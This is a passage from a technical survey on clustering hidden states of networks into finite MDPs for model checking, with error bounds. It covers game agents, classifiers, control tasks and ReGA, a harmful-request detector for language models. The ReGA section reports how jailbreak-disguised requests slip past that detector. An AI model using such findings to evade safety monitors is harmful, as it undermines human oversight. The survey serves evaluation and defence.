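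Tappler and colleagues use their models similarly, but to find successful policies rather than failures. They expect the first model to be inaccurate because of the dimension reduction and clustering, so CASTLE keeps testing its policies in the environment. During these tests, the environment may move to a cluster to which the model assigns zero probability, so they track up to four possible model states at once. Their evidence that the final policies work comes from the test episodes rather than from the probabilities PRISM computed.

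Replays also give an error bound that doesn't depend on the clusters. If a policy completes 300 independent episodes without a crash, its crash probability per episode is below 1% with 95% confidence, provided the test conditions match those the policy will face in use. The bound covers only the replayed policy. The checker may have missed a more dangerous policy when it searched the clustered MDP, for example because the data contained no crash that would have led to it.

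## What experiments on control tasks, games and language models found

Without an error bound, only experiments can show how accurate a clustered model is. Researchers have built such models from the hidden layers of game-playing agents, speech recognisers and language models, and from the observed states of simulated vehicles. They have tested whether the models explain a network's behaviour, help to find its mistakes or produce good policies. They have hardly ever compared the probability a model checker computes for an event with how often that event happens.

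### Atari games

In the oldest of these experiments, from 2016, Zahavy and colleagues studied deep Q-networks that played the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. A deep Q-network estimates the value of actions and doesn't predict the next screen, so it is not a world model. However, the activations of its last hidden layer can serve as a latent state.

Zahavy and colleagues first inspected a t-SNE map of these activations by hand. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the map showed that the agent first dug a tunnel through the left side of the wall and then tried to keep the ball above the bricks. One cluster came from a bug in the game emulator that let the ball pass through an unfinished tunnel. They take this as a sign that the activations reflect how the game behaves and not only how it looks. In Seaquest, the map separated states with a rescued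 diver on board from those without, although having a diver did not raise the network's estimate of future reward.

The automatic analysis used k-means with a temporal window and tried 15 to 25 clusters. In the resulting finite model, the semi-aggregated MDP, an action is a move from one cluster to another and may take many time steps. The action "go from cluster 3 to cluster 5" always leads to cluster 5, so the counts of recorded moves only estimate how often the agent chooses each action. This is a reasonable way to describe one agent, but a model checker that could choose freely among these actions would report that the goal is reachable with probability 1 whenever some chain of recorded moves leads there.

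The model also leaves out moves with an estimated probability below 0.1. This makes the diagram easier to read but would be a serious gap in a safety analysis. If the agent lost the ball on 5% of its visits to a cluster, the model would show no risk there.

To test the model, Zahavy and colleagues computed a value for each cluster from the model's rewards, durations and probabilities. They measured the relative error

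$$\frac{\lVert v - v_{cl} \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $v_{cl}$ contains the model's values and $v$ the true ones. Since they didn't know the true values, they used the network's own estimates, averaged over each cluster. The two sets of values were very similar. However, the network's estimate was also one of the three coordinates used for clustering, and the network can be wrong. In the same paper, Zahavy and colleagues report that it gave wrong values to the opening states of games.

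They chose the final model by four criteria: this value error, the k-means objective, the share of transitions that leave a cluster, and the entropy of the transitions. None of 10,000 models with random clusters scored better, but this is a weak test because almost any grouping of similar states should score better than random clusters.

Zahavy and colleagues used transition probabilities to predict failure. They built a model from 100 recorded games and estimated its transition probabilities twice, once from the highest-scoring games and once from the lowest-scoring ones. They then followed 60 new games and flagged a game as soon as its moves fitted the low-scoring estimates better than the high-scoring ones. The unflagged games scored above the average of all 60, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman.

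The transitions between clusters therefore contained some information about how a game would go. Flagging games was meant to let a human or another program take over in time, but nobody took over the flagged games, so the experiment doesn't show how much an intervention would have helped.

Zahavy and colleagues used a toy example to show how much the clusters depend on the choice of vectors. An agent walks through a maze to a ball and returns along an overlapping route. Clusters based on position mix the two trips. When they mirrored the coordinates of the return trip, which moved it to a separate part of the space, the clusters matched what the agent was doing. They argue that a deep Q-network learns such a representation by itself. The maps for the three games support this, but a sensible-looking map is weaker evidence than a test of predictions.

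### Speech recognition

A recurrent network for speech or text updates a hidden state with each new piece of input, much as a Dreamer model updates $h_t$. Researchers have tried to turn such networks into finite automata since the 1990s, when Omlin and Giles divided each axis of the hidden state into equal intervals. In 2018, Du and colleagues used the same kind of grid to test DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech recogniser, looking for recordings that a person can understand but the network transcribes wrongly.

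Running a fifth of the training data through the network produced about 44 million hidden states with 2,048 entries each. PCA reduced each state to three numbers, and a grid divided the resulting space into cells. The cells that the training data visited became the states of an MDP. The last two columns of the table show the share of these cells that 100 test recordings reached at first and the share that the tool reached after altering the recordings for 12 hours.

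| Intervals per axis | Possible cells | Visited cells | Reached at first | Reached after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 553 | 26.1% | 43.2% |
| 20 | 8,000 | 3,291 | 20.1% | 40.5% |
| 50 | 125,000 | 40,589 | 12.3% | 36.2% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 263,106 | 5.5% | 28.4% |

The alterations included background noise and small changes of pitch, speed and volume. The tool kept an altered recording for further alteration if it reached new cells. In a separate test with 10,000 altered recordings, those that visited more unfamiliar cells tended to have more transcription errors.

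Du and colleagues prefer finer grids because they distinguish recordings better. With the finest grid, more than 85% of altered recordings shared at most a tenth of their cells with the original, although the two sounded much the same. For model checking, however, a finer grid would leave less data per cell. The finest grid averages about 170 recorded states per cell, compared with about 79,000 for the coarsest, and the transition counts must also be split by input.

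The experiments used only which cells a recording visited. Du and colleagues also defined measures based on transitions but left evaluating them to future work, so the experiments provide no evidence about the MDP's transition probabilities.

They describe the MDP as an over-approximation of the observed behaviour, because it allows every recorded sequence as well as sequences that combine parts of different recordings. The MDP can still lack transitions that would appear in a new recording.

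### Text classification

Dong and colleagues used k-means instead of a grid and did run a model checker. They trained 20 recurrent networks, ten LSTMs and ten GRUs, to classify strings and texts. Eight of the ten datasets were artificial. For example, the networks had to label strings of letters and parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The other two datasets were film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and IMDB, which the networks had to label positive or negative.

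For each text, they recorded the sequence of clusters that the hidden state passed through, followed by the label the network assigned. An algorithm related to IOAlergia then built a probabilistic automaton from these sequences. To classify a new text, they followed its clusters through the automaton to the state reached after the last word. The model checker computed the probability of reaching each label from that state, and they chose the more probable label. In their worked example, the probabilities were 0.85 for "positive" and 0.15 for "negative".

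Their main measure is fidelity, the percentage of test texts for which the automaton and the network choose the same label. They compared their method with an earlier one that also clusters hidden states but keeps only the most frequent transition from each cluster:

| Data | Most frequent transition only | Probabilistic automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita grammars (strings of 0 and 1) | 64 | 94 |
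| Balanced parentheses | 55 | 85 |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 64 | 89 |
| IMDB reviews | 62 | 96 |

In their introduction, Dong and colleagues summarise the gain on real reviews as a rise from below 60% to over 90%. The gain in their detailed figures is a little smaller but still large.

The automaton can achieve high fidelity here even if its transition probabilities are poor. The network computes its label from the last hidden state alone, and the automaton receives that state's cluster as input, so the two will usually agree if most hidden states in a cluster lead to the same label. Dong and colleagues have the automaton read the network's trace rather than the text because they want it to explain the network, not replace it. A world-model user who wants to predict 50 steps ahead doesn't have the future trace to give the automaton.

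Another method, which builds a deterministic automaton by querying the network, scored about three percentage points higher in fidelity on the artificial data. But it did not finish within 400 seconds on either set of reviews, because it has to consider every word in the vocabulary. Clustering hidden states avoids this problem, which helps explain its appeal for larger networks.

More clusters usually improved fidelity, but for the GRU trained on IMDB reviews, fidelity fell as the number of clusters rose from two to ten, and the automaton grew from 5 states to 1,505. Dong and colleagues suspect that the learning algorithm failed to find a concise model. On balanced parentheses, the automaton shrank from 26 states to 13 as the number of clusters rose from six to ten.

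They also used the automaton to detect texts that had been slightly altered to fool the network. They divided the probability of the network's chosen label by the probability of the other labels and treated a low ratio as suspicious. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random altered text has a lower ratio than a random ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. With 1,000 texts of each kind, the best scores were about 0.85 for Rotten Tomatoes and 0.93 for IMDB.

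The detection score was not clearly related to fidelity as the number of clusters changed. A finite model that scores well on one of these tests may therefore score worse on the other, and neither can replace a test of reachability probabilities.

Wang and colleagues published their tool DeepSeer in 2023 to help programmers understand and debug recurrent networks. They sorted hidden states into 40 groups with a Gaussian mixture model and displayed the groups and the transitions between them as a diagram. The resulting finite model agreed with the network on 99.88% of test texts when detecting toxic comments, 97.04% when detecting insincere questions, and 85.59% when sorting news into four topics. Agreement hardly improved with more than 40 groups.

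The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because about 92% of the training comments for that task were harmless. On similar data, a model that always answered "harmless" could agree with a good classifier on most comments. A single state could also include both classifications. After visits to one state, the network provisionally classified the text as toxic 39,948 times and harmless 5,046 times, so labelling that state "toxic" would disagree with the network on 11% of visits.

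In a study with 28 participants, those who used DeepSeer identified the causes of wrong predictions more accurately than those who used LIME, a popular tool that explains one prediction at a time. This is good evidence that clustering can help people find bugs. DeepSeer's diagrams were a guide for people, and Wang and colleagues did not run a model checker on them.

### Control tasks

CASTLE, the 2023 method of Tappler and colleagues, comes closest to the full procedure because it uses PRISM to compute policies and then runs them. It clusters environment states, which are short vectors of two to eight numbers, such as positions, angles and speeds. It therefore avoids encoder errors and the difficulty of measuring distances in a latent space with hundreds of dimensions.

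Tappler and colleagues tested four standard simulations:

- In Acrobot, a two-part pendulum has to swing its tip up to a given height.
- In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land on a marked area.
- In Mountain Car, a weak car has to build up enough speed to climb a hill.
- In Cartpole, a cart has to keep a pole upright.

The 2,500 initial episodes came from trained agents that they had downloaded, and contained between 210,000 and 560,000 recorded states per task. They then refined the model in 25 rounds of 50 new episodes, or 15 rounds for Cartpole. In each round, PRISM computed the policy with the highest probability of reaching a goal state. The results are averages over five repetitions of the whole experiment:

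| Task | Features | Clusters | States in final MDP | Reward | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | hand-made | 256 | 472 | −113 | 42% |
| Acrobot | automatic (LDA) | 256 | 482 | −156 | 4% |
| Lunar Lander | hand-made | 512 | 1,122 | 213 | 81% |
| Lunar Lander | automatic (LDA) | 512 | 1,100 | 103 | 35% |
| Mountain Car | all, rescaled | 256 | 363 | −136 | 42% |
| Cartpole | all, rescaled | 128 | 213 | 195 | 88% |

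These results show that a few hundred states can be enough to control a continuous system. In Lunar Lander, the policy with hand-made features outscored two of three neural-network agents trained for the task and came close to the third. In Cartpole, the average of 195 matches the usual threshold for solving the task.

The choice of features mattered much more than the size of the model. To make features by hand, a person proposes a few quantities and checks that a small decision tree can still predict the trained agent's actions from them. In both tasks where Tappler and colleagues compared these with automatic features, the automatic features gave an MDP of nearly the same size but a much worse policy.

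"Goal reached" means different things in different rows. In Acrobot, it means reaching the target height within 100 steps. With a limit of 130 steps, the figures rise from 42% to 82% for hand-made features and from 4% to 35% for automatic ones. Tappler and colleagues write that their policies complete Mountain Car easily, so the 42% in that row probably counts only episodes that matched the demonstrating agent's average reward of −110.

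The table also gives results for the best policy rather than the last one. If chance affects which policy does best in testing, the reported performance will tend to be slightly too high.

Changing IOAlergia's parameter $\varepsilon$ made little difference. Four rounds of new data were enough for a good Acrobot policy with hand-made features, and eight were enough for Lunar Lander. Each experiment took 60 to 90 minutes on a laptop.

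Tappler and colleagues compare how much data CASTLE and reinforcement learning need. For Mountain Car, CASTLE used about 490,000 time steps, while the neural-network agent needed a million. But CASTLE's first 300,000 steps came from that trained agent, so someone without one would have to train one first or find another source of successful episodes.

### Running a policy from the finite model

To apply PRISM's policy, CASTLE has to decide which state of the MDP matches the current situation. The nearest cluster doesn't settle this, because IOAlergia may have split a cluster into several states. The possible states that CASTLE tracks form a belief, a list with weights that add up to 1, which it updates at every step:

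1. Start with all the weight on the MDP's initial state.
2. Look up the action that PRISM's policy recommends in each possible state, and draw one of these actions at random according to the weights.
3. Carry out the action and measure the distance from the environment's new state to every cluster centre.
4. List the states that the MDP could have moved to. Give each one the weight of its predecessor, multiplied by a factor that is larger if its cluster centre is closer to the environment's new state. If there are several predecessors, add up their contributions.
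5. Keep the four states with the largest weights and rescale these weights to add up to 1.

Step 4 does not use the MDP's transition probabilities. A transition with probability 0.01 counts as much as one with probability 0.99, and only the distances to the cluster centres distinguish them. Tappler and colleagues chose this so that the belief relies on what the environment actually did.

This makes the policy more robust, but the tested policy then differs from the one PRISM analysed. PRISM's analysis assumes that the agent's state in the MDP is always known and that the agent takes the action recommended for that state. The tested agent may instead mix the recommendations for four different states, so PRISM's success probability would not necessarily apply to it even if the MDP were perfectly accurate.

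Tappler and colleagues do not report the success probabilities that PRISM must compute to find the policy, so readers cannot tell whether its prediction was close to the 81% success rate they measured in Lunar Lander. They concluded from visual inspection that unsuccessful landers hover near the landing area instead of crashing. They did not use PRISM to compute the probability of a crash, which would have been the natural query for a safety analysis.

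The time limit would complicate such a comparison. Mountain Car episodes end after 200 steps, but the clusters don't record how much time has passed. In a model that merges early and late visits to the same place, running out of time becomes a random event that can happen at any visit, even near the start of an episode.

### Language models

Large language models have much bigger hidden states than the older recurrent networks. LUNA, a framework from 2023, builds Markov chains from them to detect abnormal inputs and other problems. According to Wei, Wu and Sun (2026), in *ReGA*, it needs between hundreds and millions of abstract states to work well. They argue that a model built for one purpose can be much smaller. Their own method, ReGA, detects harmful requests and answers with 32 clusters:

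1. Collect 256 harmless and 64 harmful requests, each with and without an answer, which makes 640 texts.
2. Run the texts through the language model, record the hidden state of its middle layer, and reduce it to eight numbers with PCA.
3. Cluster these vectors with k-means. Let $u(c)$ be the share of harmless texts among the training texts in cluster $c$.
4. Follow the harmless texts word by word and count how often the hidden state moves from each cluster to each other cluster.
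5. For a new text, find the clusters $c_1, c_2, c_3$ of the last three hidden states and compute

$$\text{score} = u(c_1) + u(c_2) + u(c_3) + \hat{P}(c_2 \mid c_1) + \hat{P}(c_3 \mid c_2)$$

A text counts as harmful if its score is below a threshold. The steps in the text are tokens, which may be parts of words.

In one example that uses five hidden states instead of three, the text is a request for a program that exploits software vulnerabilities. The first three states fall in a cluster with $u = 0.92$ and the last two in a cluster with $u = 0.12$, so the first part of the score is 3.0. Moving between the two clusters has a probability of only 0.01. The total score is 4.8, below the threshold of 5.34.

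Staying in the second cluster also has a probability of about zero, because harmless texts almost never stayed there. The Markov chain describes only harmless texts, so it can flag unusual texts but can't predict what the language model does with harmful ones. A model checker would therefore compute the probability of reaching a harmful cluster for harmless texts alone.

Wei and colleagues tested ReGA on six open models with about seven billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Mistral. These models are small and dated by 2026 standards. On test texts from the same two collections as the training texts, ReGA achieved an average AUROC of 0.975 for requests and 0.985 for requests with answers. On other collections, with the threshold that worked best in training, it flagged 87% of harmful texts and accepted 97% of ordinary ones.

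It did much worse on requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, catching 35% with the same threshold and 27% with a more lenient one. On WildJailbreak, a collection of elaborately disguised requests, it caught 14% and 9% respectively.

The drop is relevant to model checking, although ReGA doesn't use a checker. People who disguise requests search for texts that the detector misjudges, much as maximising over policies favours actions whose estimates are too favourable by chance. Good results on typical data are therefore weak evidence of accuracy in either case.

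The study includes one of the few tests of whether transitions add information beyond the clusters. For requests, cluster scores alone gave an AUROC of 0.920, transitions alone gave 0.865, and the two together gave 0.975. The order in which the hidden state visits the clusters therefore carries information that the clusters alone do not.

The choice of layer also mattered. For Llama 2, the middle layer gave an AUROC of 0.996 for requests, while the layer a quarter of the way through the network did no better than guessing. The k-means seed mattered less. Over five seeds, the AUROC for requests to Vicuna, another of the six models, ranged from 0.965 to 1.000.

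Wei and colleagues also built a general-purpose Markov chain in the style of LUNA. With the threshold that worked best in training, it caught 21% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, compared with 81% for ReGA. The comparison favours ReGA because Wei and colleagues built the LUNA-style model themselves and tested it on a task for which LUNA was not specially designed. The result still supports the idea that clusters should depend on the question being asked.

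### What the tests can detect

| Study | Vectors clustered | Size of finite model | Model checker | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zahavy and colleagues | Game agent's hidden layer | 15–25 clusters | No | Network's value estimates, game scores |
| Du and colleagues | Speech recogniser's hidden states | 553–263,106 cells | No | Transcription errors |
| Dong and colleagues | Text classifiers' hidden states | 5–1,505 states | Yes | Agreement with the network, altered texts |
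| Wang and colleagues | Text classifiers' hidden states | 40 clusters | No | Agreement with the network, user study |
| Tappler and colleagues | Environment states | 213–1,122 states | Yes | Reward and success of policies |
| Wei and colleagues | Language models' hidden states | 32 clusters | No | Detection of harmful texts |

Most of these tests depend on the order of the model's numbers rather than their size. Suppose an error in the automaton cubed the odds for all the probabilities that Dong and colleagues computed for the labels "positive" and "negative". A probability of 0.85, which is odds of about 5.7 to 1, would become 0.995, or about 182 to 1. A 15% risk would therefore become 0.5%. Fidelity wouldn't change, because the more probable label would stay the same for every text. The AUROC wouldn't change either, because the texts would keep the same ranking by suspicion, so neither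 test would reveal the error.

Both studies that used a model checker could easily have run a direct test. Dong and colleagues could have taken all the texts that reached a given state of the automaton and counted how many ended with the label "positive". Tappler and colleagues could have reported PRISM's success probability next to the measured one. With 250 test flights, a measured success rate of 81% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, small enough to show that a prediction of 99% is wrong. Checking predictions about rare crashes would take far more flights.

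None of the six studies clusters the latent states of a trained world model. Xia and colleagues clustered such states only to check whether nearby states belonged to nearby places, and Duan and colleagues used the clusters to guide exploration. Results from other systems apply only partly to world models. CASTLE used at most eight numbers per state, including the speeds needed to predict the next state. The text classifiers received every word from outside, whereas a world model in an imagined rollout continues from its own predictions, so its errors can build up before any transitions are counted.

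## Ways to build a finite model with a bound

Several groups build finite models whose answers have a proved error bound. Some change only the transition table, while others replace the clusters or train a new encoder. In general, the more of the error a method's bound covers, the more the method assumes about the system and the more data or computing time it needs.

### Intervals on the counts

The smallest change keeps the clusters and replaces each transition probability with an interval, which gives an interval MDP. Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, describe this as an infinite family of MDPs, one for every choice of probabilities that lie within the intervals and add up to 1. A model checker can compute the best and worst answers over the whole family. To find the lowest crash probability that a policy can guarantee,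 it sets $v = 1$ in crash clusters and solves

$$v(i) = \min_a \max_{P \in \Gamma(i,a)} \sum_j P(j)\, v(j)$$

in the others. Here $\Gamma(i,a)$ contains all next-cluster distributions that the intervals allow for action $a$ in cluster $i$. The policy picks the action, and the solver picks the worst probabilities.

Finding the inner maximum is easy. The solver first gives every next cluster its lower limit. It then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous cluster and moving to the next most dangerous whenever a cluster reaches its upper limit.

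Suppose the earlier robot has 50 recorded tries at driving slowly in the narrow passage, and we count how many end in a given outcome. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval for that outcome's probability excludes every value that would produce a count at least as high as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time. It also excludes every value that would produce a count at least as low less than 2.5% of the time.

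| Next cluster | Tries | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 30 | 0.60 | 0.452 to 0.736 |
| Narrow | 19 | 0.38 | 0.247 to 0.528 |
| Crash | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0005 to 0.107 |

In the worst case, Crash gets 0.107, Goal gets 0.452 and Narrow gets the remaining 0.441. The crash probability is then

$$v = 0.107 + 0.441\,v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{0.107}{0.559} \approx 0.19$$

The ordinary clustered MDP gave a crash probability of 0.032, but the data are compatible with anything from about 0.0007 in the best case to almost 0.2 in the worst.

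The figure of 0.19 is still somewhat optimistic, because each interval has a 5% chance of being wrong. The robot's table has 16 entries, counting the zeros. Being 95% confident in all of them at once requires about 99.7% confidence in each, and the worst case from Narrow then rises to about 0.30.

Transitions with a count of zero need intervals too. The robot never crashed directly from Start in 100 tries with either action, but that result is compatible with a crash probability of up to 0.036. With 95% intervals for the zeros as well, the worst case from Start is about 0.23. In Start, driving fast is now better than driving slowly because it gets the robot out sooner.

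Nazeri and colleagues point out that upper limits learned from data are never zero, which makes the answers to some queries trivial. For example, the worst-case probability of ever crashing can be 1, as it can with smoothing.

Intervals on counts need no extra data and little extra computation, but they account only for sampling error, and only if the visits are independent. In the earlier braking example, a million tries would give a very narrow interval around 1%, but that interval would still be wrong on ice.

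### Intervals that hold for every state in a region

To cover the variation inside a cluster as well, the interval has to be valid for each of its members:

$$P_{low}(j \mid i,a) \le P(j \mid z,a) \le P_{up}(j \mid i,a) \qquad \text{for every } z \text{ in } i$$

If one state in a cluster crashes with probability 0.1 and another with 0.3, the interval must include both values. The distributions the solver searches over then include the true next-cluster distribution of every state in the cluster. Because this holds at every step, the true probability of a crash cannot exceed the worst case of the interval MDP.

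Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build such a model for neural-network policies that choose their actions at random. They assume a known, deterministic environment, so the policy is the only source of chance. Their method builds the model outwards from the initial states:

1. For a region of states, compute the lowest and highest probability that the policy gives to each action. An optimisation method called mixed-integer linear programming finds limits on the network's raw outputs, which are then converted into limits on probabilities.
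2. If some action's probability varies too much within the region, split the region and repeat.
3. Use the environment's equations to find a region that contains every state the action can lead to.
4. Stop after the chosen number of steps and compute the highest possible probability of failure.

The solver also chooses which part of a split region the system is in. The ordinary clustered MDP in the braking example did not have this choice.

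Bacci and Parker tested three tasks: keeping a ball bouncing with a paddle, keeping a car from hitting the one in front, and balancing a pendulum. In the table, "fine" means action probabilities could vary by at most 0.33 within a region. "Coarse" means that they could vary by up to 0.5 and that the program merged regions contained in earlier ones.

| Task | Steps | Shape of regions | States | Failure probability at most | Minutes |
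|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 20 | Rectangles | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball | 20 | Octagons | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Cars | 7 | Rectangles, coarse | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cars | 7 | Octagons, fine | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 |

Both bounds for the ball are correct, and they concern the same policy and starting positions. The policy never fails within 20 steps, but rectangles are too crude to prove it. A high bound is therefore not evidence that a policy is dangerous. The added precision takes so much computation that these short horizons were typically the longest Bacci and Parker could check within three hours.

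The weights of a world model are known, so one could in principle bound the gap between the world model and its finite model in a similar way. However, these policies had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons and took only a few numbers as input, whereas a DreamerV3 latent state has thousands of entries. The bound would also not account for errors in the world model itself.

### Learning the intervals from data

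Nazeri and colleagues do not need the environment's equations. They need recorded transitions and Lipschitz constants, which limit how far the next state can move when the current state or action changes and the random noise stays the same. They divide the state space into a grid. For a given cell and action, they then process each recorded transition as follows:

1. Draw a box around the observed next state, large enough to contain the next state of every point in the cell under the same noise. In each coordinate, the box extends in both directions by the Lipschitz constant times the largest distance from the recorded state to any point in the cell. If actions are continuous, it also needs a margin for the difference between actions.
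2. For each possible destination cell, count the boxes that lie entirely inside it and the boxes that touch it.
3. Calculate the lower limit of the interval from the number of boxes inside and the upper limit from the number that touch, using one-sided exact binomial limits.

Suppose that 60 of 100 boxes lie inside a destination cell and 75 touch it. With 95% confidence in each limit, the interval runs from 0.51 to 0.82. The difference between 0.60 and 0.75 comes from the size of the starting cell. The rest of the interval's width comes from the limited number of samples, and only this part shrinks with more data.

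These intervals cover both sampling error and variation inside cells, and the transitions come from the real system, so there is no separate world-model error. The guarantee holds for all policies of the finite model at once, at a chosen overall confidence level (95% in the experiments). It therefore covers a policy optimised on the same data, whereas optimising an ordinary clustered MDP can select a policy whose value is overestimated by chance.

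The number of intervals grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With $\kappa$ intervals per axis, $n$ axes and $|A|$ actions, a full table needs $2\kappa^{2n}|A|$ limits. Nazeri and colleagues reduce this by estimating each coordinate separately and multiplying the results:

$$P(j \mid x, a) = \prod_{l=1}^{n} P_l(j_l \mid x, a)$$

Here $j_l$ is the position of the destination cell along axis $l$. This factored model needs only $2n\kappa^{n+1}|A|$ limits. With four axes of 30 intervals each, that is 6,750 times fewer than the unfactored model needs. Measured memory use in this case fell about 24-fold, because both programs already used sparse storage.

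Factoring also tightens the bounds. A box only has to fit inside the destination cell along one axis at a time. There are also fewer intervals to estimate, so each can be narrower at the same overall confidence. The table shows the guaranteed probability of completing the task, in percent, with 1,000 and 25,000 samples for each pair of cell and action.

| System | Axes | Cells | Full table, 1,000 | Factored, 1,000 | Full table, 25,000 | Factored, 25,000 |
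|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 40,000 | 35 | 49 | 89 | 91 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 125,000 | 0.1 | 27 | 86 | 92 |
| Planar robot | 4 | 810,000 | out of memory | 50 | out of memory | 87 |

The planar robot has nine actions, so 25,000 samples per pair add up to about 180 billion transitions. A fast simulator can supply them.

Factoring requires the noise in each coordinate to be independent of the noise in the others. Latent states will often violate this, because one event, such as a car coming into view, can change many entries at once. The need for Lipschitz constants is another obstacle, as it was for bounding the variation inside clusters.

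### When a finer grid does not help

Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) prove in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* that, for interval MDPs, smaller cells do not always bring the bounds closer to the true probability, even when the dynamics are fully known.

Suppose the true probability of reaching the goal in one step is 0.5, and the random noise is divided into ten equally likely parts. For each part, the states reachable from the current cell straddle two cells. Five parts each lead to a different pair of goal cells, and the other five lead to pairs of cells outside the goal.

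Each of these 20 cells is reached with a probability between 0 and 0.1. The upper limits add up to 1 for the ten goal cells, and also for the ten other cells. The solver can therefore put all of the probability on the goal or none of it, so the bounds on reaching the goal are 0 and 1. With a finer grid and the noise split into 20 parts, each upper limit falls to 0.05, but there are twice as many cells, so the bounds stay the same.

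The reachable states keep crossing cell borders because the dynamics stretch the cells. If the image of a cell is always larger than the cell, it cannot fit inside one cell of a uniform grid, however fine the grid is. Gracia and Lahijanian's result covers only interval MDPs built by checking which cells the reachable states lie in or touch. Nazeri and colleagues use the same kind of check to compute their data-driven intervals, so a finer grid may not always tighten those either. Other ways of calculating the intervals do converge for some systems, such as those with additive Gaussian noise.

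A set-valued MDP avoids the problem by keeping the pairs together. It records that with probability 0.1 the next state is in one of two particular cells. If $C$ is the set of noise parts, $P(c)$ the probability of part $c$ and $S_c$ the set of cells it can lead to, the lowest probability of success under an action is

$$\sum_{c \in C} P(c) \min_{j \in S_c} v(j)$$

In the example, this gives exactly 0.5, and so does the corresponding maximum. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that the bounds for such models converge to the true optimal probability as the cells shrink. The proof covers tasks with a fixed number of steps. It assumes that the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant and that the noise spreads the next state out smoothly, which excludes deterministic dynamics.

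They compared the two models on a temperature controller that has 20 steps to bring the temperature to between 20.75 and 21.25 without leaving the range from 19 to 22. After eight rounds, with 1,280 cells for the temperature and 256 for the noise, the set-valued model's upper and lower bounds were within 2 percentage points of each other. The interval model's bounds did not improve. A simulated cart in two dimensions showed the same pattern, with the interval model's lower bound close to 0 and its upper bound close to 1 over much of the space.

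### A latent space that preserves the verdict

The grids above divide the original state space, which is impractical when states are camera images or long sensor readings. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* trains an encoder so that a verification result in a small latent space also holds for the original system. The system has no noise and is controlled by a fixed policy.

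The main difficulty is that an encoder which reduces the number of dimensions maps many real states to the same latent point. These states may move to different places, so the point has a set of possible successors rather than one. Let $f$ be the real dynamics, $E$ the encoder and $E^{-1}(z)$ the set of all real states that it maps to $z$. The successor set is

$$g(z) = \{E(f(x)) : x \in E^{-1}(z)\}$$

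The method builds a finite model from these sets in five steps.

1. **Train a constrained encoder.** The network must be convex in its inputs and satisfy some further conditions on its weights and activation functions. If the real dynamics are continuous, every successor set is then connected, meaning that it has no separate islands. The training loss favours small successor sets and penalises large changes in the distances between states. Without the terms that keep successor sets small, latent states moved apart rapidly from one step to the next.
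2. **Mark the goal and the unsafe regions.** The method encodes many sample points from each unsafe region, draws the smallest convex shape around them and enlarges it by a safety margin. It shrinks the goal by removing every latent point that might also represent a state outside it. This deals with label errors, with a stated confidence.
3. **Learn the successor sets.** An additional variable $c$ indicates which of the real states behind $z$ is present. The successor is then a single point, $\tilde g(z,c)$. A Gaussian process, a regression method that also estimates its own uncertainty, predicts each coordinate of this point. If $\mu$ is the prediction and $\sigma$ the estimated uncertainty, the error satisfies
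   $$|\mu(z,c) - \tilde g(z,c)| \le B\,\sigma(z,c)$$
   where $B$ limits how irregular the true function can be. To cover the whole successor set, the method takes the lowest and highest predictions over all values of $c$ and adds the largest possible error on both sides.
4. **Build the finite model.** The method divides the latent space into cells and adds a transition from one cell to another whenever the error bounds allow it. The result is a nondeterministic transition system, which lists possible transitions without giving them probabilities.
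5. **Check every path.** If all paths from a cell reach the goal and avoid the unsafe regions, then every real state in the allowed region that the encoder maps to this cell does the same. In the experiments, the confidence was at least 99.99%.

This approach accounts for the information the encoder loses, prediction errors and variation within cells. However, it cannot give a bound such as "the crash probability is at most 3%", because the finite model has no probabilities.

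In the largest test, which has 26 numbers per state, a neural network steers a simulated robot past obstacles to a goal. Training the encoder took about 8 minutes, fitting the Gaussian process about 1 minute, and building the finite model 104 minutes on average. Over five runs, the method verified 48% of the latent space, give or take about 4 percentage points.

That figure is a share of latent area, so it does not mean that 48% of real situations are safe. Near an obstacle, one latent cell contained the starting points of both a safe and an unsafe trajectory, so no correct method could declare that cell safe.

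Reducing the number of dimensions can also make verification more precise. In a three-dimensional test system, some coordinates changed so slowly that the finite model allowed the system to stay in the same cell forever, so the method could not prove that the system would reach the goal. The two-dimensional encoder mixed slow and fast coordinates. The finite model then showed the system leaving each cell, and the method verified nearly all of the latent space.

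The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The dynamics must be free of noise and smooth enough for the bound $B$ to exist, and the user must know $B$ or derive it from a Lipschitz constant. The paper allows this constant to be estimated from samples, but an estimate that is too low would invalidate the bound. The method also assumes independent samples and enough data to learn the additional variable $c$ accurately. Because the encoder must be convex, the user would also have to train a new encoder rather than reuse the latent states of an existing world model.

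### Models trained to be discrete

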